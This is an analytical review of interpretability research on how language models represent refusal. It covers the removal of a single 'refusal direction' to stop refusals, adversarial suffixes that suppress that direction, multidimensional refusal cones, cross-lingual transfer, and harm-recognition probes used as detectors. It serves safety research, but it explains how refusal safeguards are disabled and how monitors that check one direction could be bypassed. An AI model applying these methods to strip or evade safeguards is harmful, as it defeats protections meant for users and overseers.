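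The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Every edited model scored lower on it than its original, and in the largest model of each family the drop was between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the direction affects more than plain refusals, and a model may need something similar to reject a false premise.

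### An attack that suppresses the same direction

These interventions require access to a model's internals. The researchers also tested whether an attack through ordinary text affects the same direction. They studied one adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an automated search had found to defeat refusal, in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the suffix attached, the component along the refusal direction fell to about its level on harmless requests. Random text of the same length didn't have this effect. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

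This result links an ordinary attack to the direction the researchers had found by other means, and makes it less likely that the direction is an artefact of the interventions. They acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one small model. Other attacks may get a harmful answer while leaving the direction active.

### How the direction meets the first token

In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last position before the reply, where the model computes the first output token. In these models, the refusal direction is therefore found at the same step that produces the start of the refusal prefix. In the other four, the direction came from a marker token slightly earlier.

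That suggests an explanation that fits both lines of evidence, in which the direction raises the probability of a refusal prefix and the model then tends to continue consistently with it. A single vector could then control an answer of several hundred tokens because it would only have to determine how the answer begins.

The experiments fit this account but don't establish it. The selection method favours it, because it ranks candidate directions by their effect on the first token. The main tests did score whole answers, so the result isn't just an artefact of the ranking. But they removed the direction at every position, including those in the answer, so they can't show whether it still matters once the reply has begun. A better test would remove the direction only before the reply, or only after a refusal prefix is in place. Kwon's experiments with a harm direction suggest that more than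 one position matters, at least for recovering from a harmful opening.

Removing the direction does more than block a few words. Arditi and colleagues found that an edited model could still write the stock phrases of a refusal, but it no longer tended to use them in response to harmful requests.

Later work has mostly kept the first token as its measure. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) compares the probabilities of refusal and non-refusal tokens at the start of the reply, using a separate list of refusal tokens for each language. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni. The measure works there because all 300 refusals opened with "I'm", while none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", including 60 that the model gave only because the researchers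 had removed the direction. Removing random directions had almost no effect on the first-token score. A model that refused in more varied words would be harder to measure this way, and a search based on the first token might miss its refusal direction or find a poor one.

The position may also make a single direction easier to find. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations really use there, with the *participation ratio*

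(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis. If ten axes had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be 10. Just before the reply, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four open models whose residual streams have thousands of dimensions. Inside the request it was much higher in the three conventional chat models, between about 27 and 97 depending on the model and the method. By the last marker token, there seems to be little left to represent except what kind of reply comes next. Finding that one direction controls refusal at such a narrow point is less surprising than finding it in the middle of the request, where the model is still processing the content.

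### Whether training created the direction

Arditi and colleagues found that the direction from the chat model already distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the base versions of their models. They suggest that refusal training uses a representation from pre-training rather than building one. If so, training would need to do little more than connect that representation to a new way of opening the answer.

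Reblitz-Richardson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that post-training builds most of the refusal direction from scratch. The evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. The same contrast between requests gives different directions in the base and chat models, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. That similarity is roughly twice what a matched random comparison would give, so the base model does contain a weak precursor. But it stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late checkpoints, so the base model's direction was not gradually turning into the refusal direction.

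The two findings may be compatible, because they come from different measurements as well as different models. For example, the harmful and harmless means in a base model could lie 10 units apart, along a direction with a cosine of 0.155 to the chat model's refusal direction. They would then be 1.55 units apart along the refusal direction. If individual requests varied by only about 0.3 units along it, the two groups would hardly overlap, even though nearly 98% of the squared distance between the means would lie in other directions. A base model can therefore separate the two groups along a direction that accounts for little of the difference between their means. Taking both measurements on the same models would show whether this explains the findings.

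### Does a single direction mean that the training was shallow?

Directions can steer many features of a model's behaviour, most of which have nothing to do with safety training. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cites work that steers truthfulness and work that steers reasoning habits such as expressing uncertainty and backtracking. A model learns much of what distinguishes true statements from false ones from an enormous amount of text in pre-training, so it would be odd to call that learning shallow because a direction can influence it. One of the supervisors of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* made a similar point in a later review of the paper. The supervisor had already considered it standard wisdom at the time that most concepts correspond to a single direction, and had not expected the paper to attract much attention.

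Steering does not work this well on every behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a study by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours resisted steering at every layer and strength, and some moved the wrong way. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examines corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and finds that the changes needed to steer it fall into several clusters, so any single direction is a compromise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that it is still an open question which behaviours have simple linear representations. The ease of controlling refusal therefore reflects something about refusal itself, not just about steering.

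Refusal might be easy to steer because of how models express it, though, rather than how they learned it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and found that steering worked better the more closely a concept lined up with the model's output tokens. The last step of a model is roughly linear, so adding a direction shifts the token scores by about the amount that the direction would produce on its own. A behaviour that almost always begins with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" is therefore easier to steer than one that could begin with any word. On this view, refusal would be easy to steer even after much longer training, as long as it kept the same few openings.

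The objection is right that a direction shows where a model is sensitive, but not how much training produced that sensitivity or how far into an answer the training reaches. The objection is weaker against the removal result. Adding a large enough vector can push a model towards many behaviours that it normally produces in other ways. But when removing one direction stops a behaviour across a hundred varied requests and leaves general ability almost unchanged, the model probably has no equally strong second route to that behaviour. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on a narrow mechanism, except where a system prompt seems to supply such a route. To connect narrowness with shallow training, someone would have to run the same search on behaviours with different training histories, such as a politeness habit from chat training and a grammatical rule from pre-training, and compare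 the effects of removing one direction for each.

### The researchers' own limits, and newer models

Arditi and colleagues present their result as evidence that a refusal direction exists, and don't claim that their method is the best way to find it. Their search relies on several rules of thumb, and they expect better methods to find cleaner directions. They don't claim to know how a model computes the direction from a request or turns it into text. They named the direction for its effect, and say it might represent harm, danger or something with no simple meaning. They tested only open models available in early 2024 and warn that the result might not hold for larger models or other training methods.

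The finding has held for some newer models. Epifantsev and colleagues used the same kind of contrast on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing requests the models refused with requests they answered. They measured the direction at the last token of the prompt in Qwen and five tokens from the end in Llama, the positions Arditi and colleagues had selected for the earlier models of those families.

Reblitz-Richardson got more mixed results with three chat models, measuring how often they refused harmful requests and how accurately they answered 48 questions of moral judgement.

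| Model | Refusals before removal | Refusals after | Moral judgement before | Moral judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75.0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 47.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% |

OLMo and Qwen followed the usual pattern. They stopped refusing, and their moral judgement stayed within the range that random removals produced. Llama kept about half of its refusals, and its judgement got clearly worse. At half-strength removal, it still refused 90% of the harmful requests, but its judgement had already dropped by about 8 points. Llama's refusal direction apparently carries something that moral judgement also depends on.

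Llama's remaining refusals are weaker evidence against a single refusal direction than they appear, because Reblitz-Richardson edited only one layer of each model. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, which prevents later layers from adding it back. Llama may stop refusing only when the direction is removed at every layer, or it may have other mechanisms that produce refusals, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

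*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares the 2026 models Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their predecessors and concludes that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder.

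## Tests of whether there is only one refusal direction

The experiments by Arditi and colleagues support the claim that changing one direction is enough to change refusal. A stronger claim is that the model represents refusal in only one dimension, so no other direction matters. Later studies tested this stronger claim by looking for other directions with a different search method, in other kinds of refusal and in other languages.

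### Searching for the effect directly

Difference-in-means finds what separates harmful from harmless requests on average, and researchers check only afterwards whether it controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for a vector that controls refusal. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They optimized it so that adding more of it made refusal more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

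They tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On JailbreakBench, removing the difference-in-means direction gave attack success rates between 53% and 80%, and removing the gradient-found direction gave a rate within about two points of that in every model. Removing the gradient-found direction did less damage to TruthfulQA scores, with losses about 40% smaller on average across the models. The score of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 61.1 to 56.7, compared with 52.8 when they removed the difference-in-means direction. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on this benchmark therefore came from how they estimated the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

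The new direction has different side effects from the old one, so the two can't be identical, but they could still be close. To find out how much the directions that work can vary, the researchers looked for whole regions of them.

### Cones of refusal directions

Take N perpendicular vectors of length 1, b₁ to b_N. The *cone* between them contains every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

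where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.8, 0.6) but not (0.8, −0.6). In a *refusal cone*, every such direction should control refusal on its own.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. The least effective directions got weaker as the number of dimensions grew, and they weakened faster in smaller models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they weakened sharply at five dimensions. The researchers suggest that larger models can hold more of these directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the largest Qwen they tested and 1,536 in the smallest.

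Removing any one direction in a five-dimensional cone is supposed to stop refusal by itself. Five separate refusal mechanisms would behave differently, because turning one off would leave four working. The directions between the cone's edges work too, so b₁ to b₅ needn't correspond to five parts of the model.

A cone could even surround a single direction. Suppose the model reads refusal only from d = (b₁ + b₂)/√2. A harmful request has a component of 10 along d, and the model refuses if at least 6 remains. Removing b₁ leaves

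10 × (1 − (1/√2)²) = 5,

which is too little. Removing b₂ does the same, and removing any direction between them leaves even less. The whole cone would then control refusal, although the model used only one direction. With five dimensions, removing an edge would take away just a fifth of the component, so the edges should become less effective as cones grow. The measurements show roughly this pattern.

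One experiment suggests that the directions differ in what they affect. On the smaller Gemma 2, the researchers drew a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful answer to each request. This worked better than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction removed, though the advantage faded as the number of attempts grew. Different directions may defeat refusal on different requests, or they may just damage different answers.

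### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged at that layer. But later layers take the whole activation as input, so the component along v may affect what they add along r. Suppose the component along v is 2, the component along r is 1, and the next layer adds half of the component along v to the component along r. The component along r then becomes 2, but if v is removed first, it stays at 1, half as large.

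Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, and removing either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Directions r and v meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v),

where x is the normal activation and x₋ᵥ is the activation when v has been removed there and at all earlier layers. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activation points along the other. In practice, the search penalised such changes over the first 90% of the layers, so the independence is approximate.

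The researchers found several refusal directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Removing any of them worked clearly better than removing a random direction, but each further search tended to find a weaker one. The first had a success rate of around 36%.

The best evidence against a one-dimensional representation of refusal comes from removing a direction independent of the difference-in-means direction. When the researchers did this, the difference-in-means component stayed close to its usual level, but the model complied with many requests it would otherwise refuse, so that component can't be all that determines refusal. Removing the difference-in-means direction leaves the independent directions nearly unchanged but eliminates most refusals, so they can't sustain refusal on their own. The independent directions seem to contribute to a shared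 decision more than they serve as backups.

Removing several independent directions together supports the view that refusal depends on more than one direction. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the success rate rose with each independent direction removed, and removing four gave a higher rate than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement.

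Gradient descent could also find directions that affect the output but play no part in how the model normally refuses. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes to reduce the component along the first independent direction. The suffixes did so, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. Input text alone can therefore move the activations along that direction, but this movement may not have caused the compliance, because the researchers also optimised the suffixes to produce an affirmative opening. They acknowledge that training all their directions on the same target answers may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

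### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as being unable to hear a recording or lacking the information needed to answer a question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 ordinary ones.

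In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, different samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities above 0.95. Directions from different categories varied much more. The similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, but only 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests, and −0.06 between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The directions fell into two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't carry out or understand.

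Steering with these directions had much more uniform effects. At high strength, nearly all of them made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of both the harmful and the harmless test requests. Directions can't differ much once a model refuses almost everything, so the intermediate strengths are more informative. At one of these, the model refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. But when strengths are chosen so that the model refuses about two-thirds of the harmless requests, the directions that can be compared all make it refuse 95% to 100% of the harmful ones. The directions seem to differ mainly in how strongly they cause refusal, and offer much the same trade-off between safety and *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen 7B, where it barely changed either refusal rate.

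The reasons given in the refusals did depend on the direction. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, all its refusals cited its own limits, such as being a text-based AI. With the direction for professional advice, they all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the first direction also most often produced safety refusals.

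To explain why such different directions act so similarly, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. The top-1,000 lists for any two categories shared between 731 and 977 features. The paper also reports a core of 878 to 893 features present in all 11 lists, which can't be right because some pairs of lists share as few as 731.

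Even the pairwise overlaps may be inflated, because lists this long could include many features that hardly distinguish the two groups. Steering provides better evidence. In Gemma, steering with only the top ten features for each category raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while random features had much weaker effects. There is probably a shared set of refusal features, but its size is uncertain.

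The categories also had their own features, including some for crime instructions and others for transcribing audio. A language model wrote these descriptions, and they depended on the examples it saw. It described the same feature as responding to malware requests in one dataset and to requests to transcribe attached media in another.

### Removing directions from different categories

Removing a direction gives less uniform results than steering. Removing one safety direction from Gemma left at most 15% of the refusals in each safety category, but 34% to 45% in the four categories about inability or unclear requests. Some kinds of refusal therefore do not require the safety direction.

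The requests used to compute a direction mattered even more. The next table shows the share of refusals across all 11 categories that disappeared when a single direction was removed.

| Requests used to find the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
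| Even mix of categories, average | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short questions with terse refusals, average | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Another selection of safety requests | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues that refusal has a common component because most category directions failed while a mixed one succeeded. But the high rates that its main text reports for an even mix match those of other selections in its detailed results, where the even mix did only moderately well.

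On Gemma, the directions computed from the two selections of safety requests removed 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals, even though both selections came from the same dataset. Since the second direction removed most refusals, the failure of the first can't show that no single direction is enough. The requests in the first selection probably differed from the harmless ones in ways that had little to do with refusal, and averaging preserved those differences. A difference-in-means direction can therefore be stable and still be a poor estimate of what controls refusal.

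### The same direction in other languages

If a model has a common refusal component, that component should also produce refusals across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested this on models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. It used the same requests machine-translated into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. Removing a direction computed from English requests greatly increased compliance in the other languages.

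The researchers then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each direction brought compliance close to or above 90% in the languages where the models normally refused. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. This is strong evidence that the models don't learn refusal separately for each language. But the requests were translations of each other, so the study can't show that different reasons for refusing share a direction.

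Yoruba was the main exception. Before any intervention, the three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and a direction computed from Yoruba transferred poorly. Adding a direction from English still cut Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, but in most other languages compliance fell to zero.

The researchers attribute weak refusal outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests. On a standard measure of how cleanly two groups separate, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Poor separation may contribute to weak refusal, but this measure doesn't predict where refusal fails.

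Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages in which the model refused at least fairly reliably transferred broadly. Directions from languages in which it rarely refused did not work reliably in any language, including others in which it rarely refused. Ivanova also found that similar directions didn't always transfer equally well, so transfer is a matter of degree and can't be predicted from geometry alone.

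The study of 14 languages also helps to explain why Llama-3.1-8B kept about half of its refusals when Reblitz-Richardson edited only one layer. In the same model, removing the English direction at every layer cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while MMLU fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. The two experiments used different requests, but the contrast suggests that the model kept refusing after the one-layer edit because later layers restored the direction, rather than because of an independent mechanism.

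### What the dispute comes to

In many open models, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop most refusals of harmful requests, and the same direction often works across languages. But the claim that there is only one refusal direction is probably false, because other independent directions also affect refusal, and removing a safety direction doesn't remove every other kind of refusal.

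*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* makes the same distinction, noting that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, removing refusal may not require removing several directions. It also cites work on Llama 3 8B that found one dominant refusal direction and smaller perpendicular ones, such as one for role-play, that modify the dominant direction's effect. This seems to describe refusal better than either a single isolated direction or a set of equal ones.

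Removing several directions can weaken refusal more than removing one. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing the difference-in-means direction from Qwen2.5 7B gave an attack success rate of 65%, and removing three or five directions from a refusal cone gave 72%. The paper's own method gave 75% with three directions and 96% with five. Removing random directions didn't reduce refusal in larger Qwen3 models, but it raised the success rate from 22% to 45% in the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the effect in small models may therefore come from general disruption.

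Removing one strong direction is usually enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so the evidence mostly suggests that extra directions don't make refusal more robust by acting as backups. They may instead give an attacker more ways to disable refusal. A monitor that checks only the difference-in-means component could miss an attack that works through an independent direction, and training a model to withstand the removal of one direction wouldn't necessarily protect the others.

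## Recognising harm and refusing as separate representations

A model that has stopped refusing may still recognise that a request is harmful. Most experiments on refusal directions can't settle this, because they compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The difference between the two groups could represent harm, refusal or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used requests that models handle wrongly to distinguish recognising harm from refusing. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

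### Harmful but accepted, harmless but refused

Some of these requests were harmful ones that the models accepted. Many of those came from Sorry-Bench, a test set with 44 categories of harm, some of which models often fail to refuse. Others were harmless requests that the models refused, taken from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. For example, Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

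The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last *template token*, meaning the last marker token before the reply. At each layer, let μ be the average activation for refused harmful requests and ν the average for accepted harmless ones. An activation h then gets the score

s = cos(h, μ) − cos(h, ν),

which is positive if h lies closer to the refused harmful requests. If the activations represent harm, harmful requests that the model accepts should score above zero, and harmless requests that it refuses should score below zero. If they represent refusal, the signs should be reversed.

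The average scores followed harm in all three models at the last token of the request, and followed refusal at the last template token. The researchers also tested the positions between these two tokens and just before them, but only the last token of the request gave the signs expected for harm in both cases and in every model.

Kwon tested whether the harm signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B simply tracks alarming words. The test varied harmfulness and alarming words independently, with 120 prompts for each combination. Harmful prompts without alarming words scored 0.98 on a harm probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's activations), and the model refused all of them. Harmless prompts with alarming words scored only 0.23, but the model refused 59% of them. In this small model, alarming words could therefore trigger a refusal without much of a harm signal.

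### Dependence on template tokens

If the refusal signal forms at the template tokens, leaving them out should weaken refusal. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the request, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, Qwen2's from 98.0% to 81.3%, and Llama 2's from 100% to 85.3%. All three models still refused more than half the time, so these tokens strengthen refusal but aren't necessary for it. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some answers not counted as refusals may have been harmless. In one of their examples, Llama 2 was asked for a tutorial on manipulating people and gave an introduction to magicians' tricks.

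Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, had already proposed that models rely too heavily on these template tokens when deciding whether to refuse, a tendency they call *template-anchored safety alignment*. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful requests, many attention heads at the final position gave more weight to the template and less to the request. The researchers then replaced some of the activations from a harmful request with activations from a harmless one. The model was more likely to comply when they replaced activations at the template tokens than when they replaced those within the request.

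We would expect part of that last result from any transformer, because a replacement at the last template token acts directly on the first output token, while a replacement within the request can affect that token only through attention. The shift in attention is better evidence because it depends on whether the request is harmful.

The template also matters for repairing models. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that if developers repair a model using a different template from the attacker's, common methods either leave the attack working or make the model worse at its task.

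### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding it to the activations on harmless requests could still cause refusals, in up to 94% of cases in Llama 3 but much less often in the other two models. Since adding either direction can make a model refuse, we can't tell from refusal counts alone whether the two directions do different things.

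Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a *reply-inversion* test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should now answer affirmatively, while "No", a word associated with refusing, means that the request is harmless.

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed them from "Certainly" to "No". Adding and subtracting the refusal direction in the same way left the answers unchanged.

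The results for the refusal direction are less informative than they look, because the model would have given those answers anyway. Subtracting the direction from harmless requests is a more useful case. The model then tended to answer "Certainly", which would mean that it judged the requests harmful. It would be strange for a model to do that because it had become less inclined to refuse. More likely, the refusal direction favours negative replies over affirmative ones, whatever the question.

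The comparison was uneven, though. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. The refusal direction could therefore influence the choice of word directly, while the harmfulness direction could influence it only through the model's processing of the request. This makes the effect of the harmfulness direction more convincing, but the test can't rule out that the refusal direction contains some information about harm.

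When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that compared it with a random direction of the same size.

Different kinds of harm also have somewhat different directions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction from requests in its own category changed the model's answer to "No" in 100% of cases. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in only 32% of cases, and subtracting the average of all categories' directions did so in 52%.

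### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues used the same scores, averaged over layers, to study successful attacks. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates (ready-made prompts into which an attacker inserts a request) generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harm score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes pushed the harm score below zero too.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B also differed in which signals they suppressed. Role-play framing suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal, while hiding a request in code suppressed both. Repeated rewording suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. The rewording attacks still succeeded, which is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines the reply. In the role-play and rewording attacks, the harm signal was strong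 again once the model was writing the harmful answer.

Fine-tuning on harmful data separates the two signals more clearly. Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. The difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last template token still worked as a refusal direction, though slightly less well after more training. So some of the refusal signal also seems to remain, and the damage may lie partly in a later step that produces a refusal from it.

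### A detector built on the harm signal

If the harm signal persists when refusal fails, it could be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' *Latent Guard* averages the activations for 100 harmful examples and, separately, for 100 harmless ones, then flags a new request if its harm score is positive. It needs no separate model and gives its result before the reply begins. The table shows the percentage of requests Latent Guard classified correctly, with results for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this task, in brackets.

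| Type of request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100.0 (100.0) | 91.0 (99.2) | 100.0 (97.8) |
| Persuasion | 41.6 (0.0) | 65.0 (6.8) | 75.0 (17.8) |
| Jailbreak template | 100.0 (76.0) | 100.0 (50.0) | 53.5 (91.4) |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 (84.4) | 78.5 (50.0) | 91.6 (50.0) |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 (45.5) | 59.3 (37.3) | 54.6 (59.4) |

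These are good results for such a simple method, especially on persuasion. But the last row weakens the claim that models recognise the harmful requests they accept. With Llama 3 and Qwen2, Latent Guard missed more than 40% of these requests, even though they were undisguised. The requests' average score may be on the harmful side, but for many individual requests the signal was missing or too weak to detect.

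Latent Guard also did worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of user conversations, it caught 34.0% of unsafe examples with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama 3, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. With Llama 2 it caught 72.7%, but flagged most of the safe examples too. The Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of the sexual content in a moderation dataset from OpenAI. Adding about 50 such examples raised this to 94.1%. Qwen2's activations evidently contained the information needed to detect this content, but the original examples were not enough to isolate it.

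### Recognition and execution

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to find a harm direction with no refusal mixed in. They disabled the attention heads most important for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then looked for what still separated harmful from harmless requests. They call this the *recognition axis*. Their *execution axis* is what the disabled heads normally add to that separation. If G_on is the gap between harmful and harmless activations with the heads working and G_off the gap without them, then roughly

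recognition = G_off and execution = G_on − G_off.

Adding the execution axis to harmless requests from Alpaca raised the refusal rate from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. Adding the recognition axis to ambiguous prompts led the models to interpret more of them as harmful. When they interpreted a prompt as harmful, Mistral and Qwen refused over 93% of the time, while Llama refused only 9.5% of the time and otherwise wrote harmful or disturbing content with a warning. Half of the prompts were narrative, though, and a story that turns dark doesn't necessarily call for a refusal. Recognition and refusal therefore seem distinct in all three models, but closely connected in Mistral and Qwen.

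When Wu and colleagues disabled the refusal heads, even adding the recognition axis at very large strengths caused no refusals. They had chosen those heads because refusal depends on them, so the result mainly shows that recognition needs them to produce a refusal, rather than proving, as they claim, that recognition and refusal are independent.

They also report that the two axes are almost opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, and close to unrelated in late ones. They interpret the early opposition as a reflex in which recognising harm suppresses the answer. The opposition could also come from the subtraction in their method. Suppose the gap along some dimension is 3 with the heads on and 4 with them off. Recognition is then 4 and execution is −1, so the two appear opposed even though the heads have only narrowed the gap slightly.

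The separation in late layers has better support. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the harm signal was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine similarity between that change and the harm direction never exceeded 0.10.

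*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) separates recognising harm from refusing in another way. Recurrent-depth models pass their activations through the same layers several times, so researchers can shorten the computation without changing any weights. With a single pass, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96% of its harm detection but only 16% of its refusal gap, the paper's measure of refusal behaviour. Some of that loss reflects general damage, because the model also kept only 40% of its ability on other tasks. With two passes, nearly all of its answers met the paper's standard for text quality and harm detection returned to its full level, but the refusal gap was still only 78% of normal.

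### Does the model "believe" the request is harmful?

Zhao and colleagues call the harm score the model's "belief", but a linear readout alone shows only that the activations contain enough information to separate two sets of examples. The model may not use that information.

A readout that identifies harm accurately can be weak evidence that the model recognises it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a readout to identify ten categories of harm and measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random request from a category above a random one from outside it. The average AUROC was 0.937 at the best layer, where guessing would give 0.5. But it was already 0.903 at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the request, so the readout there is probably using little more than vocabulary.

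Steering provides stronger evidence, because changing the harmfulness direction in the Qwen models changed their answers to an explicit question about harm. The models therefore probably use this information to make that judgement. If it were a belief, we would also expect the same internal state to guide other behaviour and cover different kinds of harm. The differences between categories and Latent Guard's failures on unfamiliar material count against this. The researchers also chose zero as the threshold and acknowledge that the right value may be different. A positive score therefore doesn't show that the model made a judgement and then ignored it.

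### The link from recognition to refusal

Qi and colleagues define shallowness by how training changes a model's output. Inside the model, the weak part may be the link between recognising harm and refusing. Fine-tuning on harmful data, some jailbreaks and shortened computation all weaken refusal while leaving much of the harm signal in place. A weak link would also help explain why Guo and colleagues could restore refusal with as few as ten safety examples, since the model would still recognise harm and would only have to relearn when to refuse.

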